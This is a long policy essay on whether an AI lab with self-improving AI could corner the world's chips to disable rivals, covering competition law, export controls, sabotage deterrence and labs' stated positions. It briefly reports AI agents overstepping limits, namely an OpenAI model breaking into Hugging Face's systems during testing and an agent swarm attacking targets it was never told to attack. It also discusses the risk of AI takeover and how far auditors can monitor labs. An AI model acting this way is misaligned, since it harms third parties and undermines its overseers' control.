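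The second step is to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson values the total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to start with some capital and have its AI use that to build more. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its monopoly ended, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion.

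Davidson would bet against growth that fast soon after AGI arrives, when he expects physical capital to double about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that the faster case had become more plausible to him, because the company would be using AI from the end of a software intelligence explosion, well beyond AGI. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times of a week. At that rate, $1 trillion would pass $400 trillion in about two months.

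He thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. It would be easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help competitors catch up. But the company would have to keep its monopoly, develop machines that reproduce very quickly, and avoid government intervention throughout. He expects governments to have strong reasons to step in, since industrial power on that scale can become military power.

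The "Eliezer plan" requires much less than half the world's factories. The lab needs enough money to outbid everyone for chips, which might be a trillion or two dollars a year. But it would have to spend that money in an economy where other companies own the factories. Davidson gives the example of American AI showing German workers how to make robots in German plants, so the new machines end up in Germany. Similarly, a lab's AI might design far better chips, but TSMC would still make them in Taiwan and could sell them to someone else.

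## What could governments, suppliers and rivals do to stop it?

Governments could probably stop a lab from buying up the world's chips, because the buying would take more than a year and a government can act within days. But they might not want to. The American government has the most power over the leading labs and could decide to help one of them. Suppliers and rival labs could slow the plan and make it more expensive, but are unlikely to stop it by themselves.

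Even a lab that took every new chip would need about 14 months to control four-fifths of the world's compute, so governments, suppliers and rivals would have roughly that long to limit its purchases. They would have much less time if self-improving AI became so capable in the first few months that the lab no longer needed more chips or could defy the authorities.

### What competition law forbids

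Section 2 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, forbids companies to monopolise a market or try to. A company can legally grow very large by making better products, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps a monopoly by improperly shutting out competitors, or if it tries to and has a dangerous probability of succeeding.

Lawyers call it "predatory bidding" when a company overpays for an input to keep it from competitors. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case is *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co.* (2007). Weyerhaeuser, a large timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its part of the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that closed in 2001, accused it of bidding up the price of logs until the mill could not profit. A jury agreed, and the award came to $79 million, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it.

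The U.S. Supreme Court set a two-part test, which BullsEye's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits* summarizes. The plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for raw materials that it would lose money on its own products, and that it would make up the loss after driving out its competitors. For the second part, the Court required a "dangerous probability" that the buyer would recover the loss through monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to push prices down. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides predatory bidding case* concluded that plaintiffs would find such cases very difficult to win.

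A lab with self-improving AI might pass this test easily. Suppose a rival can earn $50,000 from a GPU over the chip's working life, while the leader, with better software, can earn $500,000. If the leader pays $100,000 for each GPU, the rival cannot match the price without losing money, but the leader still makes a large profit. The claim fails because the leader has not bid at a loss. This defence gets stronger as the lab's AI improves. The Court also accepted that a company may have innocent reasons to bid up an input, such as being more efficient than its competitors or fearing a shortage, and a lab could plead both.

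The lab would face greater legal risk if it left chips idle, because unused chips earn nothing. Paying suppliers to refuse its rivals would also increase the risk. Courts judge exclusive contracts mainly by how much of the market they close off to competitors, and internal messages about melting everyone else's GPUs would help prove intent.

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and the European Commission can fine a company that does so up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. European law is stricter in that the Commission does not have to prove that the company could recover its losses. It is looser in that the company must already be dominant, which EU courts normally presume when its market share reaches 50%, so a lab could buy a great many chips before Article 102 applied to it.

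Competition authorities have the best chance of stopping a lab that tries to buy a supplier or a rival, because companies must report large mergers before completing them. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

### How long a case takes

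Outside mergers, the authorities usually act after the conduct has begun, and the big technology cases have taken years.

| Case | Began | First decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Almost 2 years |
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | Almost 4 years |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | Almost 5 years |
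| European Commission, Google Shopping | November 2010 | June 2017 | More than 6 years |
| European Commission, Broadcom (temporary order) | June 2019 | October 2019 | Less than 4 months |

Appeals and disputes over remedies add to these times. At the speed the scenario assumes, a lab could hold most of the world's compute before a court decided whether it had broken the law. A fine would hardly deter a company that expected to become far richer than it was when the case began.

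Judges and regulators can order a company to stop while a case continues. In the Broadcom case, the Commission suspended terms that pushed the chipmaker's main customers to buy exclusively from it. But this was the Commission's first such order in 18 years, and the terms it objected to were written into contracts. A judge deciding whether to stop a lab from paying high prices for chips would have less evidence until rivals began to run short of them.

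### Export controls and emergency powers

The American government has already forced a frontier lab to shut down its best models at short notice. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards about a day earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days.

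Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the episode as proof that the government will act. As Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael said the export controls took effect within two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model, and that the government could use them against other labs that did not cooperate.

An order like this would quickly cut off much of the income that a lab following the "Eliezer plan" could spend on chips. But American employees could still use the model inside the company, and the AI could keep improving itself. A lab with enough cash or patient investors could also keep buying chips for some time.

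The order might not survive a determined legal challenge. Rasser points out that nobody has settled whether export law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued after 11 days. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) took this as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. Under the "Eliezer plan" no similar model would be available, so officials would have a stronger reason to keep the controls, but American businesses and agencies would also lose more if the lab again shut its model down for everyone.

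The US government could use the Defense Production Act to control the supply of AI chips. Congress passed the act during the Korean War and has to keep renewing it. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials among users. It also forbids anyone to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce, a power Donald Trump used for masks and ventilators in March 2020. A president could designate AI chips within days. The lab would reply that it was using every chip it had bought, which might well be true. Hoarding is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, and executives would worry more about prison. The act does not bind chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose own governments would have to decide whether to restrict sales.

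The president could even try to take over the lab. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills overnight to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so without Congress. A president might therefore gain control of a lab before any court could intervene, but not keep it. Officials would also need the staff's cooperation if nobody else understood the lab's systems, whereas many people know how to run a steel mill.

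### What Washington set up in autumn 2026

The government can use these powers in time only if it learns early enough what a lab has built. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration began arranging for earlier warnings. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page formalisation of self-regulation. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court.

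A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up on the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC among its leaders, so the same group covers both spying and competition law. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that Michael will build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents, and that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

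Six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

These arrangements are meant for AI that misbehaves. They do not limit how many chips a lab may buy, and a lab whose AI was improving itself without incident might have nothing to report. But an auditor with good access would probably notice that AI had taken over the research, which could give officials several months' warning. The capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November, which Constantin describes, would be a clearer trigger if other labs accepted them.

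### If the government backs the leader

The US government might decide that the country needs the leading lab to win. In July 2026 Trump was considering tighter AI controls after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. But he also warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). If officials believed a Chinese lab was close behind, they could find reasons to let an American leader take chips from its American rivals.

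*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses a state-backed version of this plan and rejects it. A commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, in which the government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a single site. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang moved to Meta a few months after the paper came out to lead its superintelligence lab.

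The government could therefore use the act either to break up a hoard of chips or to help a lab build one. The act also gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out government-approved agreements. A lab with this support would not need to outbid other buyers for chips, and most of the domestic checks on it would disappear at once.

The government would probably want control in return. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses AGI development under direct government control and proposes seven safety features for such a project. If the government got control, Altman's objection to one company controlling advanced AI would apply to one government instead.

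The government also might not choose a single winner. Google, Meta and the other companies that stood to lose their chips have money, lobbyists and government contracts of their own. The administration's relations with the labs also vary widely. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. If Anthropic reached RSI first, officials might prefer to help its competitors.

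### Why suppliers might refuse

A chipmaker would make a lot of money from a lab that outbid everyone else, but only for a while. Once the lab's rivals were gone, Nvidia would face a single large customer that could push its prices down. That customer would also employ the best AI engineers in the world and might soon design its own chips. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to ration its output among many buyers, even if one of them offers more. It could do this faster than any government, because customers place large orders months before the chips are ready and a supplier can decline them.

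But a supplier that acted alone might achieve little. If Nvidia refused the lab's offer, a competing designer might accept it, and Nvidia would lose the sale without saving its other customers. Its shareholders might also prefer an enormous profit now to a healthier market later. Suppliers would probably demand a much higher price, and perhaps reserve some chips for existing customers, but it is unlikely that all of them would refuse to sell.

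Rivals can protect themselves from a deal with Nvidia by using other chips, as Google already does. The Information reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Meta were turning to several types of chip as Nvidia's became harder to get. A company has to adapt its code for training and running models to each type of chip, so switching takes time.

Designing its own chips gives a rival only limited protection, because most designs still need TSMC's factories and memory from the same three makers. A manufacturer other than TSMC would help more. A headline in The Information, *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, suggests that Anthropic has been looking for one. But a new chip usually takes a couple of years to go from first design to mass production, so it can protect a rival only if work began well before the leader started buying.

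Rivals could respond sooner by pooling the compute they already have. If the leader began with 15% of the world's compute, its competitors and their cloud providers would together have several times as much. They would have to trust each other and persuade competition authorities that their alliance was legal.

### China's separate supply

The purchase version of the "Eliezer plan" would not remove Chinese competitors, because Beijing would be very unlikely to let an American company buy up the chips that Huawei makes for China's own labs. China's domestic chip supply would therefore limit the plan even if nobody reacted in time, but that supply is small.

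China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese lab had a tenth as much compute as the American leader, a gap of a little over three doublings. If the leader's compute had been doubling every seven months, like the world's total, the Chinese lab would have roughly as much compute as the leader had two years earlier.

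A lab that far behind would struggle to match the leader by training larger models. It would be a greater threat if it stole the leader's software, because it could run the software on Chinese chips, whose supply the leader could not cut off.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

China could also try to stop an American lab by damaging its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already holds back any country that wants a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

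Their argument begins with a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it would rather disable the project than wait. The rival can predict this, so it has little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something that others will wreck.

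The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of these responses acts as a deterrent by default, because large data centres are easy to see and hard to defend. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long, and other states could interfere during construction.

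MAIM is a theory about governments, but Beijing would probably treat a leading lab in California as an American project whoever owned it. The threat of Chinese sabotage would matter most if Washington backed the lab, because the domestic checks would then be gone. If Washington opposed the lab, it could cut off the power or send in the police without resorting to sabotage.

Critics doubt that a rival would notice in time. Satellites can find a new data centre, but an intelligence explosion could take place through software changes on chips that a lab has been running for years. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy. They also suggest that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, some like those in MIRI's draft agreement. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, to protect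 its secrets. No such inspection system exists yet. A lab following the "Eliezer plan" would be easier to notice than one working quietly, because buying most of the world's new chips would raise prices everywhere.

Even a rival that noticed might not know when to act. AI improves a little at a time, unlike a nuclear test, which is unmistakable, and no single improvement may seem worth a confrontation. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though more powerful countries had insisted that it must not. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their thresholds clear beforehand, and they distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people. The move from one to the other could serve as a threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic are crossing it gradually, with AI taking over a larger share of the work every few months. Hendrycks and colleagues list thresholds among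 the "wicked" problems that have no permanent solution.

An attack might also start a war between nuclear powers, and it might gain only a few months' delay. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks would probably be enough and that physical strikes are "likely unnecessary". They propose that states agree on what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war, and that they build data centres far from cities in case they are attacked.

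Under the "Eliezer plan", cyberattacks on the leading lab would get harder as its lead grew, because it would have the best AI for defending its own networks. A government that expected this would be tempted to attack early, on weak evidence, and might hit a lab that was only serving its customers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that countries will use it to develop ways of checking on each other. With a lead measured in months, countries would need most of those checks in place before the first lab reached RSI.

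## Does any leading AI company plan something like this?

No leading AI company has announced a plan to take its rivals' chips. But OpenAI is openly trying to automate AI research, the first step of the "Eliezer plan", and AI already does a growing share of that work at Anthropic. Neither company has explained what it would do with a very large lead. The closest thing to compute denial that either company's leaders have endorsed is government export controls that keep advanced American chips out of China.

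### Why some staff thought of Anthropic

The OpenAI employees who heard the name as a dig at Anthropic were thinking of Yudkowsky's connections there. 龙 does not describe these connections, but several are public. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had donated to MIRI for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, runs a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI millions of dollars.

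So people at Anthropic know Yudkowsky's ideas well, and some of the same donors have supported both organisations, but that doesn't mean they agree. Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accused pessimists of a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that the supposed assumption was "a carefully argued conclusion". The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wants would also end Anthropic's work on new frontier models.

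The other labs have links to Yudkowsky too. Altman has credited him with a part in OpenAI's founding and DeepMind's early funding, so such links are weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

The employees may have had better reasons for their guess. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that he was believed to be referring to Amodei. Anthropic also seemed to be ahead by then. Anyone at OpenAI who expected Anthropic to reach RSI first would have thought of that company when Altman described the third endgame, whatever he called it.

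### Racing, slowing down and disabling rivals

A lab that races to lead may only want more customers, or more influence over how the industry behaves. Once ahead, it could use the lead to slow down and spend the time on safety work, or to disable its competitors, as in the "Eliezer plan". Slowing down uses up the lead that disabling competitors would preserve, so these are different policies, though people often treat them as one. But a lab that wants to slow down for a long time has a reason to stop its rivals first.

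| Company | Racing to lead | Using a lead to slow down | Using a lead to disable rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Denies that it is rushing to build safe AI first, but says that leading gives it more influence | Endorses slowing down, mainly together with others, and rejects a pause | Has not endorsed it against other companies; supports denying chips to China |
| OpenAI | Endorses staying at the frontier | Endorses shared limits, and paused alone for a short time in September 2026 | Altman rejects it; the company has made no specific promise |
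| Google DeepMind | Competes at the frontier | Hassabis has proposed a joint laboratory and common standards | Left open |

### Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier

Amodei argues that Anthropic should build frontier AI because the alternatives are worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a company that declines to build it deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, while one that builds it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed so that others will copy it, which he calls a "race to the top".

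Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave an example of how it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

He also wrote that the phrase does not mean racing to finish safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version. This fairly directly rejects the reasoning behind a pivotal act, which is that a careful group must finish first. Anthropic's strategy also depends on influencing its rivals, so it would not work if Anthropic put them all out of business.

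But Amodei admits that while leading gives Anthropic more influence, it also makes the whole field move faster. He says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead Anthropic would otherwise have been.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

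He proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the lab kept its safety promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei wrote that some kinds of agreement between labs would be legally difficult without government support.

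Labs would keep training models under this plan. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. In November he repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, quotes a company statement, apparently from Anthropic, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider discussion that is missing.

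The November essay added five principles for legislation. One of them, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), would block the "Eliezer plan" at its first step. A lab that obeyed the limit would not get the sudden surge of research, and presumably not the wealth that would follow. The limit's effect would depend on whether anyone could check work done inside a company. It would also depend on what counted as full RSI, because labs are automating their research gradually.

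Critics have questioned Amodei's motives and his reasoning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He did not think the industry should police itself. If every lab slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead, and Amodei himself presented coordination as a way for labs to slow down without sacrificing their commercial position. But a leader that wanted to disable its rivals would not ask for outside evaluators in its own offices, since they would be the first to notice.

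Mowshowitz (2026) raises another objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, a slower race would still end badly.

### Denying chips to China

Amodei does support keeping AI chips from some competitors. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that nobody should give its AI industry "a giant boost" during that critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic was still asking for tighter export controls in July, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* went further, proposing that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

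Export controls are a form of compute denial, so Amodei's policy resembles the "Eliezer plan" in that those ahead would use their control of the chip supply to keep others behind. But governments would impose the controls under public law, and Anthropic's American rivals would keep their chips. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who fears, as Altman says he does, that one company will control advanced AI, though a Chinese lab might not care much about it.

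### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, the Friday before The Information reported Altman's talk, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had already been making to federal and state lawmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court to get an order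 blocking a model. No other agency could suspend a model.

The accounts differ on what the department could stop. 龙 says it could halt training, but Stanciuc and Bloomberg, who both rely on Politico, mention only a model's release or use. A lab following the "Eliezer plan" might release nothing and let its AI improve itself in private. Blocking releases would hardly affect such a lab, and blocking "use" would help only if it covered use inside the company. Becoming very rich and buying up chips would not meet any of the bill's conditions.

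The bill could even protect a leading lab. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forcing it to withdraw two models. If the bill applied to such orders, officials would first have to convince a judge that disaster was imminent. Anthropic has obvious reasons to want this protection, and any lab that expected the government to try to stop it would have them too.

Safety advocates criticized the draft for making dangerous models harder to block than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would. They also objected that the independent evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the labs they checked. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic admitted that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

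Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected for a different reason, 龙 reported. They thought rules like these would burden new developers and lead to "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. Costly rules can do that, but they would mainly affect small companies. The "Eliezer plan" requires a lab to stop Google and OpenAI, which can easily pay for two safety assessments a year.

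### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from developing AI first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing would stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The founders thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy than Google's lab, which then led the field, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

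By 2017 the founders were worried about each other. They were discussing adding a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. That September, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, saying the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. Musk had said he feared that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being CEO. The negotiations collapsed, Musk left the board in early 2018, and the emails became public years later in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

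The founders wrote the emails in private, so the emails are better evidence of their beliefs than a press release would be. Sutskever and Brockman objected to one person controlling AGI even when that person was a colleague who provided most of the funding. But Sutskever has since left, and emails from nine years ago don't establish what the company plans now.

### The charter and the November proposal

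In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any like-minded, safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This is the nearest thing any lab has to a promise about what it will do if it is losing the race. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI also promised in the charter not to help anyone use AGI to "unduly concentrate power".

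The charter's promise to help another project is almost the reverse of the "Eliezer plan". In both cases most of the computing power could end up with one project, but under the charter the trailing lab gives up its own effort voluntarily. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Brockman expressing a similar view: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

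However, OpenAI would itself decide whether the other project shared its values, whether that project was close enough, and what helping meant. These are now practical questions because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but there is no sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause. Altman's remark in October that the company could not lose ground suggests that it does not plan to, unless he believes that OpenAI is ahead or that Anthropic does not qualify. The charter also covers only what OpenAI would do if it were behind, so it contains no promise to leave other labs their chips if OpenAI wins.

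OpenAI's recent statements oppose concentrated power in general terms. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company wrote that it did not want power to rest with "a few companies, governments, or individuals". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also raised the possibility that power could end up with a small group. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman objected to a single winner on economic grounds, writing that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

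According to Constantin, they also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits they proposed would make a lead less valuable, because rivals could catch up while the leader was still proving that its safeguards worked. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

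But a limit on how capable AI may become doesn't restrict how many chips one company may own, so a lab could stay below the threshold and still buy out its competitors. OpenAI is still working on its automated AI researcher, the first step of the "Eliezer plan", although in September it also set itself the goal, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, of finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

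### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published much less about what it would do with a lead. The best evidence is two of Hassabis's ideas for getting labs to cooperate, an old one for a joint laboratory and a newer one for an industry standards body. Google is helping to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. None of this commits Google, the largest owner of AI compute, to anything if it gets far ahead. The founders' emails show that people once feared a DeepMind monopoly more than any other.

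### What would a winner do?

The companies have said much more about how to run the race safely than about what should happen afterwards. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses how far the labs' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world, but for good reasons. Mowshowitz thinks most lab leaders know that people don't want this but have no better idea. The only alternative he could find that wasn't worse or likely to fall apart was not building superintelligence at all.

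In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's November post excellent but wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." His criticism bears on the "Eliezer plan" because a lab could end up following it without having planned to. If a lab were a year ahead, with no agreement on what came next and a rival it considered careless, its leaders could decide that they had to keep chips away from that rival, at least for a while, even if they had sincerely opposed monopoly for years.

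### Can Altman reject the endgame and keep racing?

Altman told employees that one company should not control advanced AI, and also that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. These views are consistent if he wants every lab to slow down but does not want OpenAI to do so alone. Falling behind would reduce the company's influence over any future rules. It might also make the third endgame more likely, because the leader would have one fewer strong competitor.

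Altman's behaviour gives this reading some support. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Altman publicly agreed and said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since let in at least some evaluators. OpenAI also gave something up by pausing in September, although the pause followed an accident that would have made it harder to carry on as normal.

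Whether two labs can escape this position depends on which outcome they want most. Suppose a lab assigns a value of 4 to both labs slowing down, 3 to racing while the other slows down, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. Let p be the probability that the other lab will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so the lab should slow down if p is above two-thirds. Evaluators who can confirm what each lab is doing would raise p, so Altman's policy of racing until others agree could lead to a real agreement.

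Now suppose the lab values racing alone at 5, because it would rather win than have everyone be careful. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever the other lab does. Only penalties for racing, not promises or evaluators, would change its decision. Altman's words fit the first set of values, but his rivals can't see his preferences and may plan for the second.

His position could feed the race, because a competitor that hears that OpenAI cannot yield has a reason not to yield either, and each can cite the other as justification. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. The money and talent they devote to keeping up go partly into automating research, which brings the starting point of the "Eliezer plan" closer. Efforts to secure supplies in advance, like OpenAI's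 memory agreements, also give other labs a reason to fear being shut out.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Altman argued in 2015 that someone would build advanced AI anyway and that it had better not be Google. Founding OpenAI did prevent Google from having the field to itself, which was part of the aim. But it also created a second frontier lab, and some of its employees left to start a third, Anthropic, which has its own reasons for staying in front.

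Altman's position is therefore consistent, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI would stop. He has not said publicly how many labs would have to agree before OpenAI slowed down, or what it would do if none had agreed by the time it had a working automated researcher. OpenAI could answer part of the objection without waiting for its competitors by saying exactly when its charter's promise to help another lab applies and by promising not to buy chips in order to keep them from others.

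## Is it ever right for one lab to stop the others?

It could be right for one lab to stop the others if a careless rival would otherwise probably kill everyone and nobody else could prevent it. But the lab would have to answer several hard questions correctly, and it would profit greatly from some of the answers. Even planning for this could make the race more dangerous.

### The case for acting alone

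Suppose five developers besides the leading lab are about to build superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of losing control of it and killing everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The leading lab can't lower that figure by being careful with its own AI. If governments and companies have failed to agree on limits, a lab that can stop the other five may be the only protection left.

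The five developers are putting everyone's lives at risk without having asked the public for consent, which weakens the obvious objection that the lab would act without anyone's consent. Most people accept that a firefighter may break down a door to keep a fire from spreading, even if the owner objects. In the purchase version of the "Eliezer plan", the lab would buy the chips without breaking anything, though its rivals would lose a business.

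However, a firefighter can see the fire, while a lab would be acting on a forecast about systems nobody had built yet and relying on an equally new system to carry out the plan.

### What would have to be true

It is right for one lab to stop the others only if four conditions hold. The lab's AI must be aligned well enough to stop them safely, and the lab's lead must be large enough to finish doing so. The lab must have judged correctly that the danger is very great and that no agreement is possible. After stopping the others, it must not abuse its position.

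A rough calculation shows how the case for acting weakens as the lab becomes less sure. Suppose that acting ends well only if the AI is aligned, the lab's lead is large enough and the lab shows restraint afterwards, and that any other result is as bad as extinction. Acting then gives better odds than waiting only if the risk from waiting is greater than the chance that at least one of those conditions fails.

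| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that all three hold | Acting is better only if the risk from waiting is above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 14% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 51% | 49% |
| 60% | 22% | 78% |

A lab that was 80% sure of each condition should therefore leave the five developers alone, because the 41% risk they pose is below the 49% threshold. This calculation is too harsh in one respect, since people could survive some of these failures and most would rather live under a monopoly than die. Someone who counts only extinction can ignore the restraint condition, and with the other two at 80%, the threshold falls to 36%.

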